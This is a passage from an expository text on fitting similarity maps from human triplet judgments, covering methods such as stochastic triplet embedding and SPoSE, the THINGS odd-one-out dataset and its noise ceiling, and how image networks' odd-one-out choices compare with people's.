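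Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, studied random triplets with errors of this kind. They assumed that the correct answer is always the more likely one and that errors are independent. They then limited how much worse a fitted map can predict new answers than the true map does. Their limit is roughly proportional to

√(*d* · *n* · log *n* / *m*),

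where *m* is the number of answers collected. The same product appears as in the error-free case, and halving the limit takes four times as many answers. The constants in front are too large for the limit to guarantee anything at 26,880 answers, so it shows how the requirement grows but not what it is. In practice researchers often collect far more than the rule suggests. For the 600 images and 36 dimensions in the materials study by Schmidt and colleagues, the rule gives about 199,000 answers, and they collected 1.87 million.

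As in difference scaling, the rate of disagreement also indicates how different two distances are. Turning the rate into a distance requires a link function, a formula for the probability of each answer given the distances. One common choice, with *D*(*i*, *j*) for the squared distance between *i* and *j*, is the logistic link:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*(*i*, *k*))).

Here *p* is the probability that people judge the anchor *i* closer to *j* than to *k*. It is 50 percent when *j* and *k* are equally far from *i*, 73 percent when the squared distance to *k* is larger by 1, and 88 percent when it is larger by 2.

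If the link is unknown, the same rate could correspond to many different distances. On the earlier line, *a* is at 0 and *b* is at 1. If 80 percent of people say that *b* is closer to *a* than to *c*, the logistic link implies that the squared distance from *b* to *c* exceeds 1 by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, which puts *c* at about 2.5. Another plausible link makes the probability depend on the ratio of the squared distances, *p* = *D*(*i*, *k*) / (*D*(*i*, *j*) + *D*(*i*, *k*)), which makes the squared distance from *b* to *c* 4 and puts *c* at 3. Both positions are consistent with all the answers about order.

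Jain and colleagues proved that if the link is known and there are more than *d* + 2 items, the estimated map converges to the true one as answers accumulate, even if no items are added. The result is surprising because the answers depend only on differences between squared distances, which don't change when the same constant is added to every squared distance. But only one value of the constant is compatible with a map in *d* dimensions. A large enough constant, for example, makes all the distances nearly equal, and *n* equally distant points need *n* − 1 dimensions.

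The logistic link recovers the map's overall scale, because doubling the map's size would change the predicted error rates. The ratio link does not recover the scale, because doubling the size leaves every ratio the same.

The guarantee holds only if the link is correct, and researchers who study concepts usually choose one for convenience. The guarantee also doesn't solve the problem of distant clumps. If everyone agrees that red is more like blue than like a bird, the error rate is zero, and we can infer only that the bird is far away. For this reason, the limit on the error that Jain and colleagues derived grows rapidly when the link becomes almost flat for large differences.

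### Fitting a map step by step

The theorems say when the answers determine a map but not how to find it. van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, proposed a widely used method that searches for the positions under which the recorded answers are most probable. It uses the logistic link, which they write in the equivalent form

*p* = exp(−*D*(*i*, *j*)) / [exp(−*D*(*i*, *j*)) + exp(−*D*(*i*, *k*))].

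The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the number of dimensions and place every item at random near the centre of the space.
2. For each recorded answer "*i* is closer to *j* than to *k*", calculate *p* from the current positions.
3. Add up the logarithms of all these probabilities. The total rises towards zero as the map fits the answers better.
4. Move every item a small step in the direction that raises the total fastest. Each answer pulls *j* towards *i* with a force of 2(1 − *p*) times their distance, pushes *k* away from *i* in the same way, and moves *i* in the direction that leads from *k* to *j*.
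5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total stops improving.

Suppose that *i* is at 0, *j* at 1.2 and *k* at 0.8 on a line, but in the recorded answer *j* is closer to *i*. The squared distances are 1.44 and 0.64, so *p* is 0.31. With a step size of 0.1, *i* moves to 0.06, *j* to 1.03 and *k* to 0.91, and *p* rises to 0.44. *k* is still closer to *i* than *j* is, but a few more steps would correct this if no other answers conflicted. In a real dataset each item appears in hundreds of answers or more, and its position is a compromise among them.

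The method uses the logarithm of *p*, which keeps falling as an answer is more badly violated, so one careless answer can strongly affect the map. Van der Maaten and Weinberger describe the penalty for a badly violated answer as nearly constant, but that is true of *p* itself, which cannot fall below zero, and not of its logarithm. Their variant, t-STE, replaces the exponential with a function that falls off more slowly, so the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

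The crowd kernel of Tamuz and colleagues follows the same steps with the ratio link, apart from a small constant μ that keeps the calculation stable:

*p* = (μ + *D*(*i*, *k*)) / (2μ + *D*(*i*, *j*) + *D*(*i*, *k*)).

Wilber (2015), in *Learning Concept Embeddings*, proved that the crowd kernel and t-STE formulas are identical in two dimensions for certain settings.

The choice of formula can change the map with little effect on how many answers it predicts. In a test with images of handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Weinberger found that two-dimensional maps from four methods predicted between 63 and 66 percent of held-out triplets. However, the nearest neighbour on the map showed a different digit for 66 percent of images with t-STE and for more than 80 percent with each of the other methods. A good score on held-out triplets therefore does not guarantee that the close neighbours on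 a map are right.

A broader comparison did not confirm t-STE's advantage. Vankadara and colleagues tested ten algorithms in about 500 experiments. When they varied the number of answers, the plain version beat t-STE on seven of ten datasets, both in overall layout and in predicting an item's category from its neighbours. Soft ordinal embedding, which penalises an answer unless the longer distance exceeds the shorter one by a set margin, worked best on clean answers. With moderate or heavy noise, the simple methods performed about equally well. Human answers are very noisy, so the choice among these methods probably matters less than the number of answers.

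### Local optima, dimensions and uncertainty

Because the search moves in small steps, it can stop at a local optimum, a map that no small change improves even though a better one exists. In the worst case, finding the best map is computationally intractable. Tamuz and colleagues proved that a version of their method avoids poor solutions if the link is correct and the number of dimensions is not limited. The proof does not cover the maps they fitted in practice, which had only a few dimensions.

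Simulations are more reassuring. Vankadara and colleagues gave each algorithm error-free answers that some map could satisfy completely. Soft ordinal embedding always found a map with almost no violations, and stochastic triplet embedding usually came close. A neural network built for the same task got stuck on one dataset. Human answers contradict each other, so no map can satisfy them all, and a researcher cannot tell from the remaining violations whether the search has failed. As a precaution, researchers usually start from several random arrangements and keep the best result.

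*Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) cites the dependence on the random start and the difficulty of choosing the number of dimensions as reasons to analyse triplets directly, without making a map.

Extra dimensions always make the recorded answers easier to fit, so a good fit doesn't show that the number of dimensions is right. One solution is to test each map on held-out answers, as Künstle and colleagues did for slant. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, instead measured how much the map changes when the data change. They drew many random subsets of the answers, fitted a map to each, and rotated and rescaled the maps to match. The items' positions vary more between maps when there are too few dimensions to reconcile contradictory answers, or so many that the answers only loosely constrain the positions. In their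 simulations, the average uncertainty in the positions was usually lowest at the true number of dimensions.

The same set of maps gives a margin of error for every item and every triplet. For a triplet, Lohaus and colleagues take the mean of each of the two distances across the maps. They divide the difference between the means by the sum of the two standard deviations and convert the result to a probability with the normal distribution. If the mean distances are 1.0 and 1.3 and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.3/0.3 = 1, and there is an 84 percent probability that the first distance is shorter.

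Such estimates account for noise and too few answers, but not for a wrong model. If the link is wrong or the space has the wrong shape, every map in the set can share an error, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

### If the true structure is not Euclidean

All these methods assume that the items are points in Euclidean space, the flat space of school geometry extended to any number of dimensions. They will produce a map even if that assumption is false. Human judgments can violate the basic rules of distance, and no map of points can represent those violations. Similarities that obey the rules can still fit badly into a few flat dimensions.

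Suppose people judge every fruit in a set to be closer to the category name "fruit" than to any other fruit. A two-dimensional map can match these judgments for at most five fruits. On the map, the line between any two fruits must be the longest side of the triangle they form with "fruit", so the angle between them at "fruit" must be more than 60 degrees. Six fruits would need six such angles around "fruit", which would add up to more than 360 degrees. With six or more fruits, a two-dimensional map must therefore contradict at least one judgment, however many answers the researcher collects.

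Adding dimensions solves the problem but can make the map misleading. Concepts often form a tree, in which dogs and cats belong to the mammals and mammals to the animals, and the distance between two concepts is the length of the path that joins them. Tamuz and colleagues note that any tree with ℓ end points fits into a Euclidean space of ℓ dimensions if squared distances stand for path lengths. Squaring does not change which distance is shorter, so such a map is correct on every triplet. But a tree with 1,000 end points may need hundreds of dimensions, which a researcher could easily mistake for separate properties that people consider.

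Hyperbolic space suits trees better than flat space does. The circumference of a circle grows in proportion to its radius in a flat plane, but exponentially in a hyperbolic one, much as the number of branches in a tree multiplies from one level to the next. A hyperbolic space with a few dimensions can therefore represent a large tree with little distortion.

*Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hyperbolic embedding predicts human similarity judgments better than a standard one. The study fitted two 49-dimensional embeddings to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday object concepts. One was a standard SPoSE embedding, which scores similarity by multiplying coordinates and adding the products, and the other was a hyperbolic version. On a separate test set of 15,640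 triplets, the hyperbolic embedding predicted 65.77 percent of the choices and the standard one 64.74 percent, with a noise ceiling of 67.3 percent.

The difference is statistically significant, but it may have little to do with geometry. The penalty on non-zero coordinates was about 14 times weaker for the hyperbolic embedding than for the standard one, which left the hyperbolic embedding freer to fit the choices. On a much larger validation set of 450,000 triplets, its lead was only 0.06 percentage points. A fair test would tune the penalty separately for each geometry and compare the best results. Even then, accuracy could improve only a little, because the standard embedding is already about 92 percent of the way from chance to the noise ceiling on the test set. Two spaces of different shapes can predict nearly the same choices, so high accuracy is weak evidence that people's concepts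 have the shape of the space a researcher chose.

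## The THINGS experiment on how people group everyday objects

Mapping everyday concepts takes more triplet answers than any one person could give, so researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health and several universities collected millions of odd-one-out choices online. Many comparisons between people and neural networks now use the resulting map as the human reference. The objects come from THINGS, a set of 1,854 concepts named by English nouns. All are things that people can recognise in a photograph, including animals, tools, foods, parts of the body, and substances such as grass and sand. The set leaves out abstract concepts such as justice, a limit that Riesenhuber (2020) pointed out in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the project.

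### Collecting the choices

The workers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each trial they saw three photographs side by side, without names, and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but did not specify what should make an object odd. They earned 10 cents for 20 trials and typically took just under three seconds per trial.

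The 1,854 concepts form about 1.06 billion possible triplets (1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6). At the same rate of pay, one answer to each would have cost about 5.3 million dollars, so the researchers drew triplets at random instead. The first set had about 1.46 million choices, or 0.14 percent of the possible triplets, from 5,301 workers. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, enlarged it to 4.70 million choices, or 0.44 percent, from 12,340 workers.

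Although these fractions are small, 1,854 objects form only 1.7 million distinct pairs, and each triplet contains three of them. In the larger set, every pair appeared at least once and about eight times on average. For the 49 dimensions in the first map, the rule *d* · *n* · log *n* gives about 986,000 anchored comparisons. Each odd-one-out choice amounts to two such comparisons, so even the first set had about three times that many.

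Workers earned half a cent per answer, which made careless answers a risk. For the larger set, Hebart and colleagues collected about 5.5 million choices and discarded the 15 percent that came from workers who repeatedly answered too fast, clicked in a repetitive pattern, or reported more than three different ages.

Random triplets also place each object in many different contexts. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people would probably group the tomato with the milk because both are food. Given a tomato, lipstick and a rock, they could group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. As in the materials study, the similarity of two objects is the probability that people keep them together, averaged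 over all possible third objects.

The experiment used only one photograph per concept, although THINGS has at least 12 for each. If the cup in the photograph is red, its color can affect every answer about cups. The map therefore describes 1,854 photographs, and describes the concepts only as far as those photographs are typical of them.

### How SPoSE turns choices into dimensions

Zheng and colleagues developed sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) for these data. SPoSE gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension. The score can represent how much the object has some property. Most scores should be zero, because most properties do not apply to a given object. Schmidt and colleagues later adapted SPoSE for materials.

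Here are invented scores for three objects on three dimensions.

| Object | Animal | Brown | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The similarity *S* of two objects is their dot product, the sum of the products of their scores. For the cat and the dog, this gives 1.2 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.0. The dog and the hammer have only some brown in common, so their similarity is 0.2. For the cat and the hammer, it is 0.1.

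The softmax formula turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that people judge *i* and *j* the most similar pair, and so leave out *k*, is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

The exponentials of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 are 7.39, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to 9.72. The probability that people pair the cat with the dog is 7.39/9.72, or about 0.76. It is 0.13 for the dog and the hammer, and 0.11 for the cat and the hammer. If there were only two pairs to choose from, the formula would reduce to the logistic link of stochastic triplet embedding, with similarities in place of squared distances.

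The hammer's high score for metal has no effect here, because neither animal is metal. Changing the third object can make that score matter. If the cat is replaced with a saucepan that scores 1.4 on metal and zero on the other two dimensions, the similarity of the hammer and the saucepan is 2.1, and people would leave out the dog with a probability of about 0.79.

Zheng and colleagues chose the dot product over cosine similarity so that some choices could be almost certain. Because the scores are never negative, cosine similarity would lie between 0 and 1, and the formula could never give a pair a probability above e/(e + 2), about 0.58. They also tried Euclidean distances, which gave similar but slightly worse results.

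To find the scores, Hebart and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Give every object 90 random scores between 0 and 1.
2. Take 100 recorded choices and calculate the probability of each from the current scores.
3. Calculate the loss, which has two parts. The first is the negative logarithm of each probability. In the example, it adds 0.27 if a worker left out the hammer but 2.17 if the worker left out the dog. The second part is the sum of all the scores times a constant, λ.
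4. Change the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without letting any fall below zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other choices until the fitting is complete, then delete every dimension on which all objects score below 0.1.

The second part of the loss is the penalty that removes dimensions. If a dimension's scores add more to the penalty than they reduce the prediction error, those scores all shrink towards zero.

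The penalty also merges dimensions that are nearly the same. Suppose two objects each score 0.5 on two identical dimensions, which together add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the similarity. A single dimension with scores of 0.71 adds about the same amount (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5), but each object's total score falls from 1.0 to 0.71. A penalty on squared scores would not have this effect, because each object's sum of squares would stay at about 0.5. Merging makes the map simpler, but it can hide a real difference between two properties that usually occur together.

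To set λ, Zheng and colleagues held back some choices and picked the value that predicted them best.

### The noise ceiling

To estimate the noise ceiling, the researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. The best possible predictor always names the most popular choice. If 15 of 25 people leave out the hammer, 7 the dog and 3 the cat, that predictor is right 60% of the time. The ceiling is the predictor's average accuracy over all 1,000 triplets, which Muttenthaler and colleagues report as 67.22% ± 1.04%.

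Other papers report slightly different ceilings for the same experiment. Zheng and colleagues give 67.3 percent, calculated from the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after they removed unreliable workers. Hebart and colleagues report 68.91 percent for the original set of repeated triplets, perhaps because they changed some of the rules for excluding workers. They also twice collected about 40 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets, which gave ceilings of 68.74 and 67.67 percent. Each of their three estimates is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so differences of this size are unsurprising.

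The choice of ceiling still affects how good a model looks. A score of 64.13 percent is 90 percent of the way from chance to a ceiling of 67.67 percent, but 87 percent of the way to a ceiling of 68.74 percent.

All these figures are probably a little too high, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, because they use the most popular choice in the sample rather than in the whole population. If people are equally likely to leave out any of the three objects, the true limit is 33 percent, but the most popular choice among 25 answers will receive about 43 percent on average by chance. The error is much smaller for triplets with a clear favourite.

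The ceiling applies to a single map shared by everyone. When the same person saw a triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, the ceiling was 86.34 percent. This is an upper limit, because some workers may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

### What the dimensions predict

Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained. An object typically scored above zero on 14 of them. On the repeated triplets, which they had not used for fitting, the map predicted 63.7 percent of choices, or 89 percent of the way from chance to their ceiling. Other researchers' embeddings, derived from large collections of text, predicted at most 49.3 percent. Some of that gap may be because workers saw photographs and could respond to colours and shapes that writers seldom mention.

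A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The researchers collected two or three answers to each of the 17,296 triplets among them, then refitted the map without any triplet that contained two of these objects. The new map was therefore used to predict how people would compare, say, a beaver and a pizza, although it had been fitted without any answers about that pair. It correctly predicted 59.2 percent of individual choices. The lower score is understandable because the objects all came from different categories and few triplets had an obvious answer.

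The map predicted the similarity of pairs much better than it predicted choices on single triplets. Its pair similarities correlated at 0.90 with those from the complete set of answers. Each pair's similarity is an average over 46 different third objects, so much of the disagreement about single triplets cancels out. A map can therefore be close to the average similarities and still get two in five individual choices wrong.

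The map was worse at distinguishing objects within a category. Zheng and colleagues used it to predict how typical each object is of its category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a chicken). The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.69 for weapons and 0.67 for vehicles, but −0.14 for animals. Random triplets from 1,854 objects seldom contain three animals, so they provide little evidence about which animals are most alike.

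The larger set of choices helped with this problem. Hebart and colleagues had found that the number of dimensions kept rising as they added data. From the first 1.46 million choices, they predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million, and the new map had 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as separate dimensions for plants and for green things, and others were narrower, such as dessert instead of food.

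The 66 dimensions predicted 64.13 percent of single choices, slightly less than the 64.60 percent that Hebart and colleagues report for the older map. But they correlated better than the older map with people's similarity ratings in seven of eight sets, each covering objects within one category, such as fruit or furniture. The average gain in correlation was 0.04. Improvements of this kind barely change accuracy on random triplets.

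### Naming the dimensions

The fitting produces each dimension as a column of numbers, and a person has to decide what it means. Martin Hebart named all 49 dimensions of the first map by looking at the photographs, and participants who also named them mostly agreed with him. He then named the 66 dimensions of the second map on his own.

In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) list names for some of the dimensions. "Animal-related" and "food-related" are simple categories, while "repetitive/spiky" describes how things look. Others need several words, such as "tool-related/handheld/elongated" and "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting".

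Zheng and colleagues checked what the dimensions mean without relying on the names people chose for them. In an earlier project, people had listed thousands of properties of common objects, such as "is red" or "made of metal". A regression predicted each of the 49 dimensions from these properties, with a median correlation of 0.58. People can also apply the dimensions to new photographs. After some training, online participants rated two sets of 48 new photographs on all 49 dimensions, and the similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.84 with directly measured ones.

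### How the method shapes the dimensions

The dimensions are easy to read partly because of how SPoSE works, so we can't conclude from them that people compare objects by going through a mental list of these properties.

Rotating the animal and brown axes by 45 degrees changes the scores of the cat, the dog and the hammer from the earlier example. The cat now scores 0.99 and −0.71, the dog 1.41 and −0.85, and the hammer 0.35 and 0.35. The three similarities are still 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1, so every predicted choice is the same. But the first axis now mixes being an animal with being brown, and the second contrasts the two, so neither has a natural name.

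SPoSE excludes this version because it has negative scores. The penalty also counts against it, because the absolute values of the scores on these two axes add up to 4.7, compared with 3.9 before. Many sets of axes fit the similarities in people's choices equally well, and the constraints on the scores determine which set the researcher sees. The constraints may be realistic, because a property such as being made of metal is either absent or present to some degree. But they would tend to produce readable dimensions even if people compared objects in some other way, so readability is weak evidence about what goes on in people's minds.

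Refitting the map doesn't remove this doubt, because every run has the same constraints. Zheng and colleagues ran SPoSE 11 more times from new random scores and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of the dimensions in one run had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension in another run.

VICE, a variational version of SPoSE, estimates a probability distribution for each score instead of a single number, and the spread of that distribution gives researchers a margin of error. VICE keeps a dimension only if enough objects score reliably above zero on it, which reduces the need for an arbitrary cut-off. It predicts about 64 percent of choices, much the same as SPoSE. Like SPoSE, it requires sparse scores of zero or more, so it is open to the same objection.

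A method from 2026 shows more clearly how much the number of dimensions depends on the procedure. Mahner, Lam and colleagues describe it in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (2026). They first reduced the 4.7 million choices to a similarity matrix. If *m* triplets contained a given pair and people kept the pair together in *c* of them, its similarity is (*c* + 1)/(*m* + 2). A pair that people kept together in 5 of 8 triplets gets 6/10, or 0.6. They then searched for scores of zero or more whose dot products come as close as possible to the matrix values.

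To choose the number of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues hid some cells of the matrix and checked how well maps of different sizes predicted them. The cells are not independent, so hidden values can sometimes be inferred from the visible cells, which makes too many dimensions look useful. They hid enough cells to prevent this. Their procedure selected 35 dimensions, about half as many as SPoSE, yet the map predicted 63.97 percent of choices, compared with 64.12 percent for SPoSE in the same test. Its correlation with the measured similarities of the 48 objects was again 0.90.

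Maps with 35 and 66 dimensions predict people's choices almost equally well. Neither number is a count of the properties people have in mind, and Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look meaningful. But the near-equal scores suggest that the similarities are sound, since the new method reached its score from a table that no longer recorded which third object people had seen.

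Contier and colleagues looked for the 66 dimensions in the brain activity of three people who had viewed 8,740 photographs of objects in a scanner. They predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of the dimensions, which worked better than predicting it from object categories. But the weights can compensate for any rotation of the axes, so good predictions support the map as a whole rather than these particular axes. The researchers also found that brain regions known for responding to one kind of thing, such as faces or places, depended on only a few of the dimensions. An arbitrary rotation would probably have spread those responses over many axes.

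### Placing new photographs on the map

SPoSE and VICE provide scores only for the photographs that workers judged. Contier and colleagues needed scores for thousands of other photographs, so they trained CLIP further to predict the 66 dimensions from an image. The predicted scores matched brain activity better than scores that were the same for every photograph of a concept.

A simpler version leaves the network unchanged and uses regression to predict the scores from its activations, as Schmidt and colleagues did for materials. Researchers fit the regression on the original 1,854 photographs. They then use it to predict scores for new photographs, and the softmax formula converts the scores into the probability of each choice in any triplet.

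Predicting the 49 dimensions with neural networks works well for varied objects. Researchers averaged the predictions from eight networks for the two sets of 48 new photographs that people had rated. Similarities computed from these averages correlated with the measured similarities at 0.86 for new photographs of THINGS concepts and 0.90 for concepts outside THINGS. Both correlations were higher than those obtained from people's own ratings of the dimensions.

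The predictions were much worse when all the photographs showed one kind of thing, such as vegetables or cars, with correlations of at most 0.54. The dimensions come from random triplets, which contain little information about how one vegetable differs from another, and a better network would not make up for the missing human judgments.

Scores that CLIP helped to predict are not purely human data, so using them to test how human-like CLIP is would also be circular and would overestimate the agreement between CLIP and people. If CLIP's activations lack some property that people notice, the predicted scores will lack it too.

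## Scoring image models against human choices

Once the THINGS choices were public, researchers could run any image model on the same photographs and count how often its odd one out matched the one people chose. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for nearly 80 networks, using the first 1.46 million choices, mainly to find out whether networks that are better at naming objects also group them more as people do. Later studies have largely built on their method.

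### From activations to a choice

The basic measure is zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy, where "zero-shot" means that nobody has adjusted the network to fit human choices. Suppose the three photographs show a cat on a sofa, a lizard on a leaf and a fern, and the network has only two units, one for green colour and one for animals.

| Image | Green | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 2 |
| Lizard | 4 | 2 |
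| Fern | 4 | 0 |

The cosine similarity is 0.89 for the lizard and the fern, 0.80 for the cat and the lizard, and 0.45 for the cat and the fern. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so the cat is the network's odd one out. Most people would presumably choose the fern instead, and each person who did would count as a disagreement. Guessing gives 33.3 percent agreement and the noise ceiling is 67.2 percent, so a network that scores 50 percent is about halfway between them.

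For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, the zero-shot score comes from whichever of the last two layers agreed better with people. The last layer holds the logits, one number for each category. The penultimate layer holds a more general description of the image. With the most common training objective, the logits always agreed better with people. However, the penultimate layer was nearly always a better basis for learning 12 other classification tasks.

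The networks fall into three broad groups:

- classifiers that learned from labelled photographs, mostly ImageNet but in one case JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion images;
- self-supervised networks, which learned from ImageNet photographs without the labels;
- image–text models such as CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions.

### Naming accuracy and agreement with people

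Across all the networks, accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs correlated only weakly with zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy (*r* = 0.099). Differences in naming accuracy account for about 1 percent of the variation in agreement with people (*r*² ≈ 0.01).

To check whether the explanation is simply that triplets are a poor test of what networks know, Muttenthaler and colleagues made 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, another set of labelled images, whose 100 categories belong to 20 broader classes. Each triplet had two images from one broad class and one from another, so it had a correct answer. Networks' accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Networks that name objects better also tend to be better at finding the odd one out by category, though not at predicting which image people will choose.

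The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column gives the accuracy after a linear probe, an adjustment fitted to human choices and explained later in this section.

| Network | Training | Naming | Zero-shot | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet labels | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
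| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | ImageNet, no labels | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 77.7 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 83.8 | 44.6 | 56.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images and captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B labels | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

AlexNet is by far the worst of these networks at naming objects, but before the probe is applied, it agrees with people's triplet choices more often than most of the others do. The much larger ViT-G/14 beats AlexNet by 32 points at naming objects but by only 3.5 points on human triplets.

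The networks in the table differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks that differed mainly in one respect.

Architecture, the way a network arranges its layers and connections, made little difference to agreement with human choices. Among 16 architectures trained with the same objective on the same photographs, a version of MobileNet-V2 classified 74.7 percent of images correctly and NASNet-Large 80.8 percent, but their odd-one-out accuracies were 50.7 and 51.7 percent. The number of adjustable parameters had no visible relationship with agreement either.

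The training objective, which defines what counts as an error during training, mattered more. Several versions of the ResNet-50 architecture had different objectives but nearly the same naming accuracy. Their odd-one-out accuracy was 45.8 percent with label smoothing, which discourages the network from giving any category a probability of 100 percent, and 52.8 percent with cosine softmax, which assigns categories by cosine similarity. Cosine softmax may have an advantage because the odd-one-out score also uses cosine similarity.

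The training objective also mattered for networks that learned without labels. SimCLR and a similar method, MoCo-v2, scored 47 to 48 percent. Both train a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar representations to different photographs. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which do not contrast different photographs in this way, scored about 42 percent, although both were better at naming. Perhaps the distances between a network's representations reflect how different things are only if training pushes different things apart.

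The evidence about training data is less consistent. Training the ViT-B/16 architecture on ImageNet-21K, which is larger and has many more categories, raised its zero-shot score by about six points. But EcoSet, a dataset designed partly to make networks more human-like, did not help. VGG-16 scored 52.0 percent after training on EcoSet and 52.1 percent after ImageNet. CLIP, whose training data was far more varied than ImageNet, scored below AlexNet before the probe. So the conclusion that large, diverse datasets improve alignment with people rests largely on the results with the probe, as the paper acknowledges.

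In the two multi-arrangement datasets, where people had dragged pictures around a screen, objective and training data again mattered, while architecture and size did not. The main findings therefore don't depend on the triplet format.

How well a network matches human triplet choices only partly predicts how well it matches people on other tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) measured how closely networks resemble people who are learning from images. This resemblance correlated with the networks' odd-one-out scores at 0.54 before probing and 0.61 after. These correlations are moderate, even though the learning tasks used the same photographs and took their correct answers from the odd-one-out data.

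*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* later applied the odd-one-out score to networks that generate images. Other benchmarks use different questions. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that embed both images and text matched human comparisons of images 58.5 to 63.5 percent of the time, and comparisons of texts less often. With only 100 image comparisons, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. These percentages also can't be compared with those for THINGS.

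### Errors on particular concepts

An overall score can hide large differences between concepts. To find them, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, the embedding of human choices that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which made a perfect score possible. They then grouped these triplets by the VICE dimension on which the two objects people had paired had the highest combined score. A triplet in which people paired two animals, for example, would usually belong to an animal dimension.

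Agreement was weakest on the dimensions for royal and sports-related objects, especially among networks trained on ImageNet. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, but people connect them because they know about monarchs. Many pairs of sports objects also look different and are connected by what people know about them. A network can learn to name all of these objects without learning the connections. Image–text models and the JFT-3B network did much better on both dimensions. This makes sense for the image–text models, since captions often mention what things are for and what they go with.

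More data did not help with every concept, though. Before probing, image–text models were among the worst on vehicles, and some ResNets trained on ImageNet were the best. The best ImageNet network also beat the JFT-3B network on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

Some errors are also more worrying than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE to estimate how far people would agree on each triplet. Where people would be nearly unanimous, most networks trained only on ImageNet were wrong 10 to 30 percent of the time, while CLIP and the JFT-3B network were almost never wrong. CLIP's low overall score looks less serious in this light, because it loses points mainly on triplets where people disagree, like knife, table and candelabra, whereas networks with higher totals sometimes miss the obvious answer. Averaging over random triplets gives both kinds of error the same weight.

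### The linear probe

A network may contain the information that people use but give it too little weight. The invented network above has a unit for animals, but its green unit has larger values and dominates the comparison. A linear probe tests for this by checking whether a linear transformation of the representations predicts human choices better.

If *x*ᵢ is the network's representation of image *i*, the probe multiplies it by a square table of numbers, *W*. The new similarity of two images is the dot product of the transformed lists:

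*S*ᵢⱼ = (*Wx*ᵢ) · (*Wx*ⱼ).

The softmax formula then turns the three similarities in a triplet into the probability of each choice, as in SPoSE. A computer searches for the *W* that minimises

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p* + λ‖*W*‖².

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the choice a person made, *n* is the number of choices, and ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *W*. The constant λ controls how strongly the search penalizes large numbers in *W*.

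In the example, let *W* multiply the green unit by 0.25 and the animal unit by 0.75. The cat becomes (0.25, 1.5), the lizard (1, 1.5) and the fern (1, 0). The dot product is now 2.5 for the cat and the lizard, 1 for the lizard and the fern, and 0.25 for the cat and the fern. The softmax formula gives a probability of about 0.75 that people leave out the fern, so the probed network's choice now matches theirs.

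A real *W* can also mix units together. The penultimate layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units, so its *W* has nearly 17 million entries. With that many, a probe could learn facts about particular photographs instead of a general way to weight the representation. If the same cat photo appeared in both the training and the test triplets, the probe might score well on the test by remembering it.

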